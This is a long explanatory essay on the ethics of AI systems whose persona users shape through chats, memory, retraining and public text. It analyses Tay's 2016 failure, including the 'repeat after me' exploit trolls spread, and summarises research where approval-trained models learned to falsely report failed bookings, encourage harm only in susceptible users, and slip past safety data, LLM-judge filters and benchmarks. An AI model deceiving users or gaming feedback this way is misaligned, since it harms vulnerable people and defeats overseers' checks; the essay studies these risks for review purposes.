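# Ethical review of AI systems whose personality and behaviour are shaped by users

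## What does it mean for users to shape an AI system's personality?

Many AI systems keep changing after release because of the people who use them. A chatbot may pick up a user's tone during a conversation, store notes about that user for later, or develop new habits when it is retrained on thousands of users' ratings. These changes often affect the system's *persona*, the stable pattern of tone, traits and values it shows users. The best-known failure is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users steered it into posting racist abuse.

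Saying that an AI system has a "persona" implies very little about what goes on inside it. ITPro's *Does your AI need a psychologist?*, a 2026 article for business readers, treats an assistant's personality as real in a practical sense because people recognise a pattern of communication and respond to it, whether or not there are any feelings behind it. Personality questionnaires are of limited help. The article mentions research in which just changing the order of the questions altered a model's profile.

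Developers can check a persona in several ways before releasing it to the public. *Ethical review* is structured deliberation, before a release or a change, about who may be harmed and whether to proceed. In *red-teaming*, people or programs deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. In an *A/B test*, a company gives two versions to different groups of users and compares what they do or prefer. Each method examines particular versions at a particular time, so it matters what can change afterwards, for whom, and how quickly.

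### Where a chatbot's persona comes from

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a network of artificial neurons. Each connection between neurons has a numerical *weight* that sets how strongly one affects the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. In *pre-training*, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict what comes next, so it can continue almost any text in almost any voice, including a cruel comedian's. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of examples of how the developer wants the model to behave. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate or compare the model's answers, and training shifts the weights towards the kinds of answers they preferred. Finally, the developer writes a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's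 messages, such as to be brief and friendly and avoid politics.

Researchers write a model's behaviour as π_θ(a | x), the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer a in context x. The *context* is the text the model is given, including the system prompt, the conversation so far and anything else the product adds. To get different answers from a given model, a user has to change x or θ. Users can change x through the current conversation, saved memory and settings, and public text that the system reads while running. They can change θ through periodic retraining and live updating of the weights. These are the five *channels of influence*.

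### Changing the context

Suppose a user asks for a cruel joke, gets a mild one, asks for something nastier and types "ha, perfect, more like that". His praise is now part of the model's input, so the next joke will probably be nastier too. The model's weights haven't changed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on them. ITPro's remark that an AI "evolves through interactions with human users" is therefore imprecise, at least for a single chat, where only the transcript grows. A long transcript can still pull a model some way from its intended persona, which is called persona drift. If the user opens a new chat, the model starts without the old transcript and no longer favours cruel jokes.

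If the product keeps a memory, a user's influence can last beyond a single conversation. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and the user's standing custom instructions. All of this is stored outside the model, and the product puts what seems relevant into the model's context. When the feature began in April 2024, it relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reads a user's chat history and records what looks useful. OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduces the 2026 memory system, which builds on that process. So a user who likes cruel humour never has to ask the chatbot to remember that. A few evenings of laughing at it may be enough for the system to record the taste, which can then affect a reply months later, when he wants help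 with a wedding speech.

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* relays OpenAI's own figures, in which ChatGPT's adherence to remembered preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. OpenAI's examples are harmless, like suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian, but a score for following preferences rises whichever preference the system follows. As adherence improves, one user's ChatGPT can differ more from another's.

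OpenAI advises ChatGPT users who want to remove a saved memory to delete both the memory and the chat it came from, because deleting the chat may not delete the memory, and deleting the memory leaves the chat in place. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to a topic without deleting the source. ChatGPT may list the sources behind a personalised reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. Users can also choose an unpersonalised temporary chat, which neither uses nor creates memories.

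Public text also works through x, but the x may belong to a stranger. Many assistants search the web or another collection of documents before they answer (retrieval-augmented generation); Transformer gives web search in ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. xAI's chatbot Grok runs inside the social network X, and *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* describes the 2025 version as weighing posts by X users when it produces output. If the joke lover posts his favourites publicly and they spread, a system that looks up popular jokes may show them to people who have never heard of him, without any retraining.

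### Changing the weights

When a model is retrained on users' conversations, one person's taste can affect everyone who uses it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a Stanford study of privacy policies, found that all six of the US frontier developers it covered appear to train on users' chats by default, and that some keep the chats indefinitely. The finding about training is tentative because, according to the study, the policies often leave out essential information. Policies also state only what developers may do with chats, so outsiders can't tell from them how many chats went into a given model or how much those chats affected it.

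Ratings get special treatment. Even a user who has opted out may send an entire conversation into training by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down, according to OpenAI's help-centre article of the same title. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, may likewise train on chats that users rate or otherwise allow it to use. It stores the whole conversation behind a rating for up to five years, custom styles included, and removes the link to the user's identity before using it. (The company says that it does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, even when the user has otherwise agreed to training.)

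When a user gives a cruel joke a thumbs up, the rating may affect the model's behaviour for all users, not just for him. A single rating among millions will probably make little difference, so the main concern is tastes that many users share. The usual example is a taste for flattery, because training on approval can produce *sycophancy*, which is agreement or praise at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A user can't remove the effect of his rating from a trained model himself, and OpenAI's opt-out promise covers only new conversations. To reverse the change for everyone, the developer must train the model again or carry out a *rollback*, which returns users to an earlier version.

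Live updating does the same thing with little or no wait. In its pure form, the joke lover's "ha, perfect" would change the model's weights immediately, and the next person to ask for a joke would get a slightly crueller one. A more practical form collects a few hours of reactions from all users and updates the weights in a batch.

| Channel | What changes | Who is affected | How fast | How to undo it |
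|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The transcript in the context | One user, in one chat | From the next reply | Open a new chat |
| Saved memory and settings | Stored notes and instructions that the product adds to the context | One user, across later chats | Often by the next chat; background summaries may take longer | The user edits or deletes the notes and their sources, or switches memory off |
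| Periodic retraining on logs and ratings | The weights | All users of the new version | Usually weeks or months | The developer rolls back or retrains |
| Live updating | The weights | All users of the updated model | Hours in the fastest documented products; seconds in principle | The developer restores an earlier set of weights and corrects the training signal |
| Public text read while running | Web pages or posts that enter the context | Anyone whose question brings up the text | As soon as the system can find the text | The publisher removes the text, or the developer blocks it |

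### Does any large public system update its weights live?

Liu and Mazumder (2020), in *Lifelong Learning Dialogue Systems*, proposed chatbots that would learn facts, commands and conversational skills from users while in use. They recognised that some users would deliberately teach such a system falsehoods, and suggested holding each new item in a buffer until K other randomly chosen users had confirmed it. This check works well for their example, the capital of the United States, but less well for humour, because K users may sincerely agree that a cruel joke is funny.

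Four years later, *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment without explicit ratings. People described abstract shapes for a model with 8 billion weights to identify. After each round, the original version of the same model reviewed the transcripts and judged from people's next responses whether they were pleased. Saying "good" or moving on counted in a move's favour, and a correction counted against it. The team then retrained the model on these judgements. Over six rounds its success rate rose from 31% to 82%. This is good evidence that ordinary reactions carry enough information to train on. But the game had a right answer, so pleasing the person was nearly the same as doing the task well. The method is designed to detect general signs of approval without considering the task. Applied to jokes, it would presumably count "ha, perfect"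 as a success even if the joke was cruel.

The closest commercial example comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of working programmers. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from use of the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, and uses those rewards to adjust all the model's weights. The team then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours, and its speed matters because training works best on data from the version being trained. In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

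Cursor has run an even shorter loop for Tab, its autocomplete model, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Autocomplete has almost no persona, so a change in how often it makes suggestions is about as close as it can get to a change of personality.

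These are large commercial systems. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for any one token. Such a system does update live, if "live" means several times a day, in batches and after a test. But there is no good evidence that any large public assistant changes its weights as each person talks. Transformer wrote at the start of 2026 that a frontier model's weights are frozen once it is deployed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar complaint in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, whose subtitle says the laboratories are "throwing away the most valuable data". That is too strong if taken literally, given what OpenAI says about training on chats, but he is criticising the lack of learning on the job.

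Developers are cautious about changing a model's weights partly because new training tends to overwrite what the model already knew, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. To limit this, they mix old material with the new and train in large batches. Transformer adds that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily make a model racist. Consistency matters to customers too. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's Gabe Goodhart argues for fixed weights on the grounds that "if it worked yesterday, it should work today."

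Changes to a model's weights currently reach everyone who uses it, but that may not last. Google's experimental Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model, and the module updates its own weights during use. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Either approach could produce learned changes in weights that reach only one person or firm, which would make them harder for an outside tester to find.

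### Why a test goes out of date

At its top speed, Cursor could produce 144 versions of Composer in thirty days. Behaviour can change a lot in that time without anyone intending it. Jackson and colleagues report that at one point the model began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the team had not noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. A careful test of a version from before the habit developed would not have found the problem.

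Ordinary assistants change more slowly, but still often. In *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, an Arabic article on why new models follow one another so fast, Sullivan (2026) counted a new flagship from Anthropic every 26 days and one from OpenAI every 51 days so far in the second half of 2026. He cautions that many of these releases repackage an earlier flagship at a different price, so the count overstates how much the technology has changed. But a cheaper model under a familiar name still has different weights, so testers need to test its persona separately.

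Even if the weights stay the same, the developer can rewrite the system prompt overnight, the web pages that the system retrieves change by the hour, and the system's memory of each user keeps growing. A tester who opens a fresh account sees the persona a new user would see, without the months of stored preferences, such as a liking for jokes, that a long-time user brings to every chat. In ITPro, Luke Budka of the marketing agency Definition advises businesses to re-evaluate an assistant's behaviour after launch. For a product with memory, that re-evaluation has to include accounts with a history.

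## What happened with Tay, and did its developers owe the public extra care?

Microsoft tested Tay before launching it on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. The company described the chatbot as research into "conversational understanding". Tay's persona was a 19-year-old American girl with "zero chill", meant to amuse Americans aged 18 to 24. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), the engineers trained it on anonymised public data and some lines by professional comedians, and expected it to learn the rest from the people it talked to. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to each user. If Microsoft carried out those plans, users could shape Tay through conversation, memory and live updating from launch.

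Microsoft had already succeeded with a similar chatbot, Xiaoice, which it released in China in 2014. By the time of Tay, it claimed Xiaoice had 40 million users. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics cites a New York Times report that people turned to Xiaoice after a heartbreak or the loss of a job, and often told it "I love you". The Center also quotes Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who suspected that Chinese censorship had protected the bot by deleting offensive messages and making users careful about what they typed. If he was right, Microsoft could learn very little from Xiaoice's good record about how a chatbot would fare on Twitter.

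The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) pieced together the timeline from posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The first thread about Tay appeared there at 11:00, and for nearly six hours people baited the bot more or less at random. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, instructions were up on 4chan. Tay posted more than 95,000 tweets in 16 hours, or roughly 100 a minute, and some of them praised Hitler or denied the Holocaust. Microsoft deleted many of the worst and took the bot offline within a day of its launch. (It must have come back at some point, because Laptop Mag's *Think Grok is bad?* counts two removals.)

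Microsoft gave two explanations. Its first statement, which Snopes (2016) reproduced, attributed the trouble to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the company's vice-president for research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. He also wrote that his team had built in "a lot of filtering", run extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. Outsiders found signs of the filtering. For example, Tay avoided discussing the killing of Eric Garner, a black man who died during an arrest by New York police. So the team had expected some people to provoke the bot and had prepared for particular topics.

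### How much of the abuse did Tay learn?

Tay could have produced an offensive tweet by repeating what a user dictated, by drawing on text that Microsoft used in training, or by using what it had learned from users that day. Popular accounts usually assume the last.

Dictation is the explanation with the best evidence. The Verge, whose report the AI Incident Database reproduces, searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies that users had asked for. A model with frozen weights could have produced these tweets, because repeating a phrase requires no learning. Exploring Possibility Space at first claimed that the dictated phrases had entered Tay's vocabulary and come up again in later conversations, but the blogger looked for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim the same day. The blogger suspected that "repeat after me" was a tool left over from development,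 which ordinary quality control should have removed, but admitted to having no access to Tay's code.

In *TayAndYou*, Smerity puts more weight on the training data. He shows a witty reply by Tay that duplicates a tweet from a month earlier, and claims that most of the replies that attracted attention, clever or offensive, were near-copies of old tweets. He thinks Tay may not have learned anything after launch. An anonymous commenter on Exploring Possibility Space, who claimed to have worked on Tay at Microsoft, called it "a search engine", which would fit with the near-copies. Nobody can check who the commenter was, and Smerity gives too few examples to support his claim about most of the replies.

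On the other side, MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, states that Tay absorbed the abuse and repeated it to innocent users (the entry also appears on PromptRiskDB). IEEE Spectrum agrees and gives the usual example. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Nobody had dictated that answer, but it may have had nothing to do with the trolls either, since a program that stitches phrases together from a large body of text will produce such sentences without any help. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching resource from the University of Texas, has a better example. A user suggested to Tay that Jews had probably carried out the 9/11 attacks, and Tay soon tweeted this as fact. If Tay was answering the same user, though, the conversation alone would explain the tweet.

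Showing that Tay learned abuse would require a phrase that was absent from its training data, that one user taught it, and that it later sent to a stranger. None of these accounts includes such a phrase. The share of Tay's tweets that were offensive is also unknown. Exame's *Em 2016, a Microsoft lançou uma IA chamada Tay no Twitter* (2026) counts more than 50 offensive messages, which would be about one tweet in 1,900, but gives no source for the number.

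Users can teach a chatbot to be abusive, and Exploring Possibility Space gives a much clearer example of this than Tay. It quotes a developer whose bot turned racist a day or two after he switched it on. He found from his logs that a single user was responsible, and months later the bot still occasionally made racist remarks.

### The argument for an added burden of care

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) use Tay in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* to argue that developers of learning software owe the public more than other developers do. They define learning software as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions.

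They contrast learning software with ordinary software such as a word processor, whose code stops changing when it is released and which somebody on the team understands well enough to trace a fault to its cause. Public beta testing works for ordinary software because developers can find the causes of the errors users report and release a patch. Learning software keeps changing while people use it, and it typically contains a neural network, which even very competent developers don't understand as well as code they have written. The developers therefore can't be confident about how it will behave after the public has talked to it.

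Miller and colleagues base the rest of their argument on the claim that developers can be confident a system shaped by its users will surprise them. Microsoft's engineers may have had no way to predict the particular attack on Tay. According to Miller and colleagues, they should still have predicted that Tay would do something unexpected, and should have reduced that risk before release. Taking the bot offline afterwards was only a reaction. The paper adapts a legal maxim: "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". Developers who release a system without a clear idea of what it might become are making other people bear the consequences of their ignorance. Miller and colleagues call this reckless, and conclude that such developers carry "an additional burden of care".

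I think the comparison with word processors conflates the opacity of neural networks with the way learning software changes. A modern chatbot with frozen weights is just as opaque as Tay was, but testers can examine the same model again tomorrow and expect similar results. Once software changes, earlier results may no longer hold. Since nearly all current AI systems are opaque, any special duty for learning software has to rest mainly on the fact that it changes.

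Tay is also an awkward example for the paper. If the worst tweets came from a forgotten command, Microsoft failed at ordinary care, and we can learn little from the case about extra care. The developer with the racist bot would have been a better example, because his bot did change and the change surprised him.

In 2011 the same authors had gone further. They wanted artificial agents to be "boringly predictable", and held that the gains from self-modifying software did not justify the risks, especially when developers understand the changes poorly and the people who trust the system can't easily notice them. The worry about unnoticed changes applies well to a persona, because a user may not notice that a companion's tone has shifted a little every week. In the 2017 paper, they also object to how human Tay appeared. Tay's account stated that it was a bot, but every tweet came with a picture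 of a young woman, which they consider an implicit deception that Microsoft should have justified.

### The four imperatives

Miller and colleagues use the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of *distributed morality* to consider who is responsible. In a system of many agents, most individual actions are close to neutral, though they may lean towards good or evil, and what matters is their effect on the environment and those who live in it. Floridi recommends building "moral aggregators", which combine the actions that lean towards good, and "moral fragmenters", which isolate those that lean towards evil. 4chan users did the reverse with Tay when they turned one person's discovery into a crowd's method within minutes.

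The authors' first imperative is that developers should control the environment in which the software first learns, using volunteers who have opted in, regulating the input, and recording how the software responds as conditions vary. They offer Candid as an example to follow. It was a social platform whose software learned to score posts and held back the worst. Because the software published nothing of its own, a mistake mostly affected one user. Candid's task was easier than Tay's, though, because its software had to judge conversations but not take part in them.

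Second, they want better law and something like the review boards that vet research on human subjects. They argue that developers and enthusiasts are too close to the technology to decide what risks strangers should bear. Their example is a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The man who died had chosen to use the system, but the truck driver in the collision had not.

The third imperative is openness about what the developers don't know. A review board needs all the details of a system, especially these gaps. Microsoft might have had to disclose that its user studies had never exposed Tay to an organised hostile crowd, if that was so, and a board could have asked why the first such test should take place on Twitter.

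The last demand, that learning software get more testing, more safety features, more filtering and a longer lead time than other software, is the least precise because it doesn't specify how much more. Microsoft could reply that it did a lot of all this. Elsewhere the paper makes a more concrete demand, that people monitor such a bot closely for at least its first 24 hours so that the public never sees the offensive output. Tay averaged 100 tweets a minute. If a reviewer needs five seconds per tweet, eight or nine people working at once could have checked everything Tay wrote at that rate before it was posted. Its replies would have been slightly delayed, but the trolls would not have got any offensive tweets published.

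### Van de Poel's conditions for a responsible experiment

Miller and colleagues also cite Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, but leave a full application of his framework to others. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if there is too little operational experience with it to assess its benefits and risks straightforwardly. Releasing such a technology is then a social experiment, even if nobody describes it as one.

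Medical experiments rely heavily on informed consent, but Van de Poel thinks it won't work for new technology, for three reasons. Developers often can't identify everyone whom a technology might affect. Even if they could, requiring consent would give each of those people a veto, however large the benefits to everyone else. And the information that a reasonable person would want before consenting may not exist yet. Tay illustrates the first problem, because it insulted the game developer Zoë Quinn by name, and a chatbot can do that to someone who never agreed to take part.

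He therefore went back to the principles behind the rules. He sorted the articles of three codes for research on people (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule) under four principles of medical ethics, then rewrote their requirements as sixteen conditions for technology.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Do no harm | 1. No other reasonable way remains to learn about the risks and benefits. 2. Someone monitors data and risks, with respect for privacy. 3. Those in charge can adapt or stop the experiment, and are willing to. 4. They contain risks as far as reasonably possible. 5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more. 6. The set-up stays flexible and avoids lock-in. 7. The experiment doesn't undermine resilience. |
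| Do good | 8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits. 9. Responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment are clear. |
| Respect autonomy | 10. The subjects know about the experiment. 11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it. 12. The subjects can influence it. 13. They can withdraw. |
| Be just | 14. Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or benefit particularly. 15. Hazards and benefits fall fairly. 16. Harm is reversible or, failing that, leads to compensation. |

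Tay's record against this list looks mixed. Microsoft ran studies before the launch, which partly meets condition 1, and it stopped the experiment (condition 3). It did much worse on containment and scaling up, because it went straight from studies to releasing Tay to anyone with a Twitter account. The launch was also only partly reversible, since Microsoft could delete the tweets but not other people's screenshots of them.

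Condition 11 seems too demanding to apply to every chatbot. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (2025), by Dekker, Bredeweg, van de Poel and colleagues, suggests a way to adjust the requirements to the risk. Developers of AI for schools would first explore the likely effects with those concerned, then test small prototypes in controlled settings, and only then run field experiments. The paper recommends this sequence for tools that leave the teacher in control, and would make it compulsory once a teacher hands oversight to the software.

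### Four objections

The defence that Tay's failure was obvious only in hindsight is weak, because others had already made such mistakes in public. Lee offered something like this defence when he said, as quoted in Business Insider's *Microsoft says it faces 'difficult' challenges in AI design*, that the company cannot "fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes". NDTV describes an earlier case, Bot or Not?, a 2014 game whose bot learned from earlier conversations and went wrong after the game spread on Reddit. Another Fortune (2016) article recalls that in 2015 Gawker got a Coca-Cola bot to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*. That bot existed only to pass on other people's messages, which makes it a very close precedent for "repeat after me". The hindsight defence has more force against the general argument that developers should expect surprises,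 because that argument doesn't tell them which surprise to prepare for. The general argument does favour safeguards that work against many kinds of surprise, such as a small first audience, a delay before publication and a quick way to stop.

The attackers acted deliberately and together, and the press largely treated them as the culprits, as Scherer (2016) noted at the time in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*. Miller and colleagues don't excuse them, but since 2008 they have held that the people who design, buy, train and deploy a system all share responsibility for avoiding harm. In *Learning from Tay’s Encounter with Social Media*, Raicu (2022) asks whether a differently designed platform would have brought out better behaviour, which might mean that Twitter shares the responsibility too.

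Scherer gives three reasons against placing most of the blame on users. It may be hard to discover where a system learned something. The bad behaviour may come from thousands of small lessons, none of which seems worth punishing. And people may teach a system badly without meaning to, or without knowing it is learning from them. The first reason doesn't always hold, since the developer with the racist bot found the culprit in the logs. The second and third matter more for today's assistants. Someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs up has done nothing wrong, even if a million such ratings teach the next model to flatter. I think the 4chan users deserve the blame for their malice, but the developer is still responsible for prevention, because the developer can change the system before strangers use it.

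The objection I find hardest to answer is that a closed trial can't reproduce how the public behaves. Microsoft's own user studies support this objection. Unlike people in a study, the 4chan users had an audience and were competing for its attention. Van de Poel only partly supports Miller and colleagues here. He starts from the *control dilemma*: a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but hard to change by the time they are clear. He doubts that better prediction can solve this, and prefers gradual introduction with monitoring. The *Editors' Overview* of a collection on experiments and new technologies describes a similar distinction that Viola Schiaffonati draws between control that relies on anticipation and control that continues after release.

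The two positions are compatible if the closed trial is only the first step, and Miller and colleagues allow for a "limited release" after it. Microsoft had many options between a user study and a release to all of Twitter. Harvard D3's *TayTweets with Trolls* suggests that Microsoft could have let Tay learn only from private messages, which would have denied trolls their public reward, or only from users and conversations that staff had approved. Readers' comments on the article add that hostile input is useful to developers, and that a private channel could collect it without the publicity. A private trial would still miss some of what happens in front of a crowd, so this approach only reduces the problem.

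Finally, predictable software may be less useful. Scherer points out that preventing a system from learning bad things may also keep it from learning good ones. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, shut down conversations about politics and religion, and if users persisted, it might leave with "im better than u bye". Harvard D3's author doubted that Zo could ever become a general conversationalist, since people have no reason to raise subjects that get dull answers. Metz and Collins, in *To give AI the gift of gab*, likewise complained in 2018 that chatbots provided little more than canned responses.

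I think this objection succeeds against the 2011 position that both neural networks and self-modifying code should be limited, because every assistant discussed here depends on neural networks. The objection does not defeat the four imperatives, because they restrict how developers release learning software and don't forbid learning. A company can collect conversations, train a new version in private, test it and then release it. Users still get a system that improves, and its weights stay the same between releases.

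### Does the duty cover models with frozen weights?

If "program" means the weights, a chatbot that only keeps notes about its users isn't learning software. But the boundary is blurry because a language model takes instructions from the text in its context. A saved note that a user likes cruel jokes can therefore affect the chatbot's behaviour somewhat as a line of code would in an ordinary program.

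It is more useful to ask whether the reasons behind the duty still apply. Miller and colleagues depart from their own definition when they criticise Tesla for experimenting on other road users, since they state that Autopilot was not learning software. Van de Poel's definition of experimental technology doesn't mention learning, so under his framework a frozen model that is new enough would still need care.

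Memory raises the original worry in a milder form. The developer again cannot fully predict the system's behaviour, because tests on fresh accounts miss the effect of stored preferences. A bad result mostly affects one person, but it is also harder to detect. Thousands of people could complain about Tay within hours, whereas if a companion slowly becomes servile or cruel towards one user, only that user sees it, and he may like the change.

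The parallel to Tay is closer with public text, because a stranger's post can reach everybody through a system like Grok. Miller and colleagues include software that deals with people "indirectly via social media", and the risk to third parties is much the same.

The remaining case is a model whose next version learns from users. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless people opt out, so Exame is too reassuring when it says that today's chatbots learn from selected data and not from open interactions. Such a model doesn't change between releases, but over a year the company and its models together behave like learning software, with users as the trainers. Unlike a team whose bot learns live, the developer can examine a finished version before the public gets it. If ratings have made that version more flattering, the developer therefore has less excuse for not knowing.

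## How does training on user approval change a system's behaviour?

Training on user approval can make a model more flattering even if every user rates it honestly. Suppose that, the night before his wedding, a man shows a chatbot his speech, which includes a cruel joke about the bride's mother. The chatbot could tell him to cut the joke or say the speech is hilarious. He sincerely prefers the second response and gives it a thumbs up. The developer wanted to know which response was better, but the rating only records which one the man liked at the time.

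Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain why sincere feedback can reward the wrong answer. People like validation. They usually rate an answer before its consequences arrive, as the groom does. They also can't see everything a system did, so a customer may thank an assistant for booking a flight without knowing that the booking failed. A wiser or more patient user could correct for the first two problems, but not for the third, because he lacks the information. (Users who give bad ratings on purpose are a separate problem.)

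### How much weight on approval is too much?

Developers often combine approval with other scores, such as experts' judgements of quality. Suppose the candid answer to the groom scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weight w on approval and 1 − w on quality, the total rewards are:

- Candid: 0.5w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.3w
- Flattering: 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.4w

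Flattery has the higher combined score once 0.7w exceeds 0.3, so w, the weight on approval, must be above 3/7, or about 0.43. These scores are invented, but the method works for any pair of answers. If flattery scores Δq lower on quality and Δa higher on approval, it has the higher combined score once w exceeds Δq / (Δq + Δa). The threshold therefore differs between conversations. If the joke is only slightly unkind and flattery lowers quality by 0.05 for the same gain in approval, the threshold falls to 0.11. If the experts see no difference in quality, flattery scores higher at any weight above zero.

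A small difference in reward can also change behaviour a lot. Developers commonly add a penalty, with strength β, for moving a model away from its starting point. If training reaches the optimum under this penalty, it multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the candid one by e raised to the power of (flattering reward − candid reward) / β. At w = 0.5, the flattering answer's reward is only 0.05 higher. With β = 0.01, its odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, so a model that flattered the groom 1% of the time before training would do so about 60% of the time afterwards. At w = 0.4, the same training would make flattery rarer.

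### An experiment with approval as the only reward

Williams and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which a model is trained only on user approval. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights that had already been through safety training. Other language models simulated the users and supplied the feedback. In each round, the team collected conversations, labelled those with especially good ratings thumbs up and those with especially bad ratings thumbs down, and trained the model on them. They repeated this with each new version until the ratings stopped improving. They trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer, the kind of data a real product gets from its users.

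The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 128,000 opening situations across four settings. The model being trained was almost entirely harmless at first, apart from some bad advice in the third setting, but it learned harmful habits in all four within a few rounds.

| Setting | Why the ratings were misleading | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Users wanted support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage drug use, theft or violence, sometimes with practical tips |
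| Booking | Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk users out of the trip |
| Advice on actions | Users who tried something harmful, such as smoking, enjoyed it and rated later answers higher | To leave out the risks, which led more users to try it |
| Politics | Users liked hearing their own opinions | To agree strongly with any view, however extreme |

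Williams and colleagues call this *feedback gaming*, meaning that a model learns to win approval through manipulation or deception instead of good answers. The booking result is the most convincing of the four because it doesn't depend on gullible users. Anyone would be pleased to hear that a booking had gone through. The advice setting is the least convincing. The team itself calls it unrealistic because the simulated users reliably enjoyed the harmful choice.

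In real therapy-like conversations, many people would value a hard truth, so the team repeated that setting with a mixed population. Users whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement, while independent users did not. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harm in their conversations while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could give opposite answers to two nearly identical messages if the description of the user's character differed. The effect persisted when the team left out the word "gullible".

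If a model can distinguish susceptible users from others, it can learn to give harmful encouragement only to the susceptible ones, even when they provide just 2% of the ratings. They give these responses a thumbs up, and the other users' ratings don't fall because those users receive different responses.

### Why safety training and standard tests fell short

The team first tried to prevent this by mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy-like conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the material.

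The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. Some versions of this filter gave the judge a plain instruction, a set of principles or a five-point scale of harm. Another used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage travel instead. For instance, it asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather, which a judge can easily mistake for considerate advice. In therapy-like talk, the judge was good at recognising harmful answers, but the model still learned to give them from the borderline conversations the judge let through.

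Standard tests missed much of the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark, and the trained models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores without eliminating the harmful behaviour, probably because general-purpose tests don't include the cues that trigger it. Even on a representative sample of conversations, harmful answers to 2% of users can raise the overall rate by at most two percentage points, so a tester would have to examine the susceptible users separately.

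Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the team let a therapy model write private notes before it answered, it almost always wrote that the harmful advice was good for the user. It sometimes proposed deceiving the user for the user's own benefit, but it rarely stated a harmful motive outright.

The experiment was limited to conversations of one or two turns, in settings where the team expected trouble. The team found similar effects in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights, but these are still far smaller than Cursor's Composer 2.5. A larger weakness is that the users were simulated. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce targeted harm if some users reward it, but it cannot show how many real people would.

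### Do real people reward flattery?

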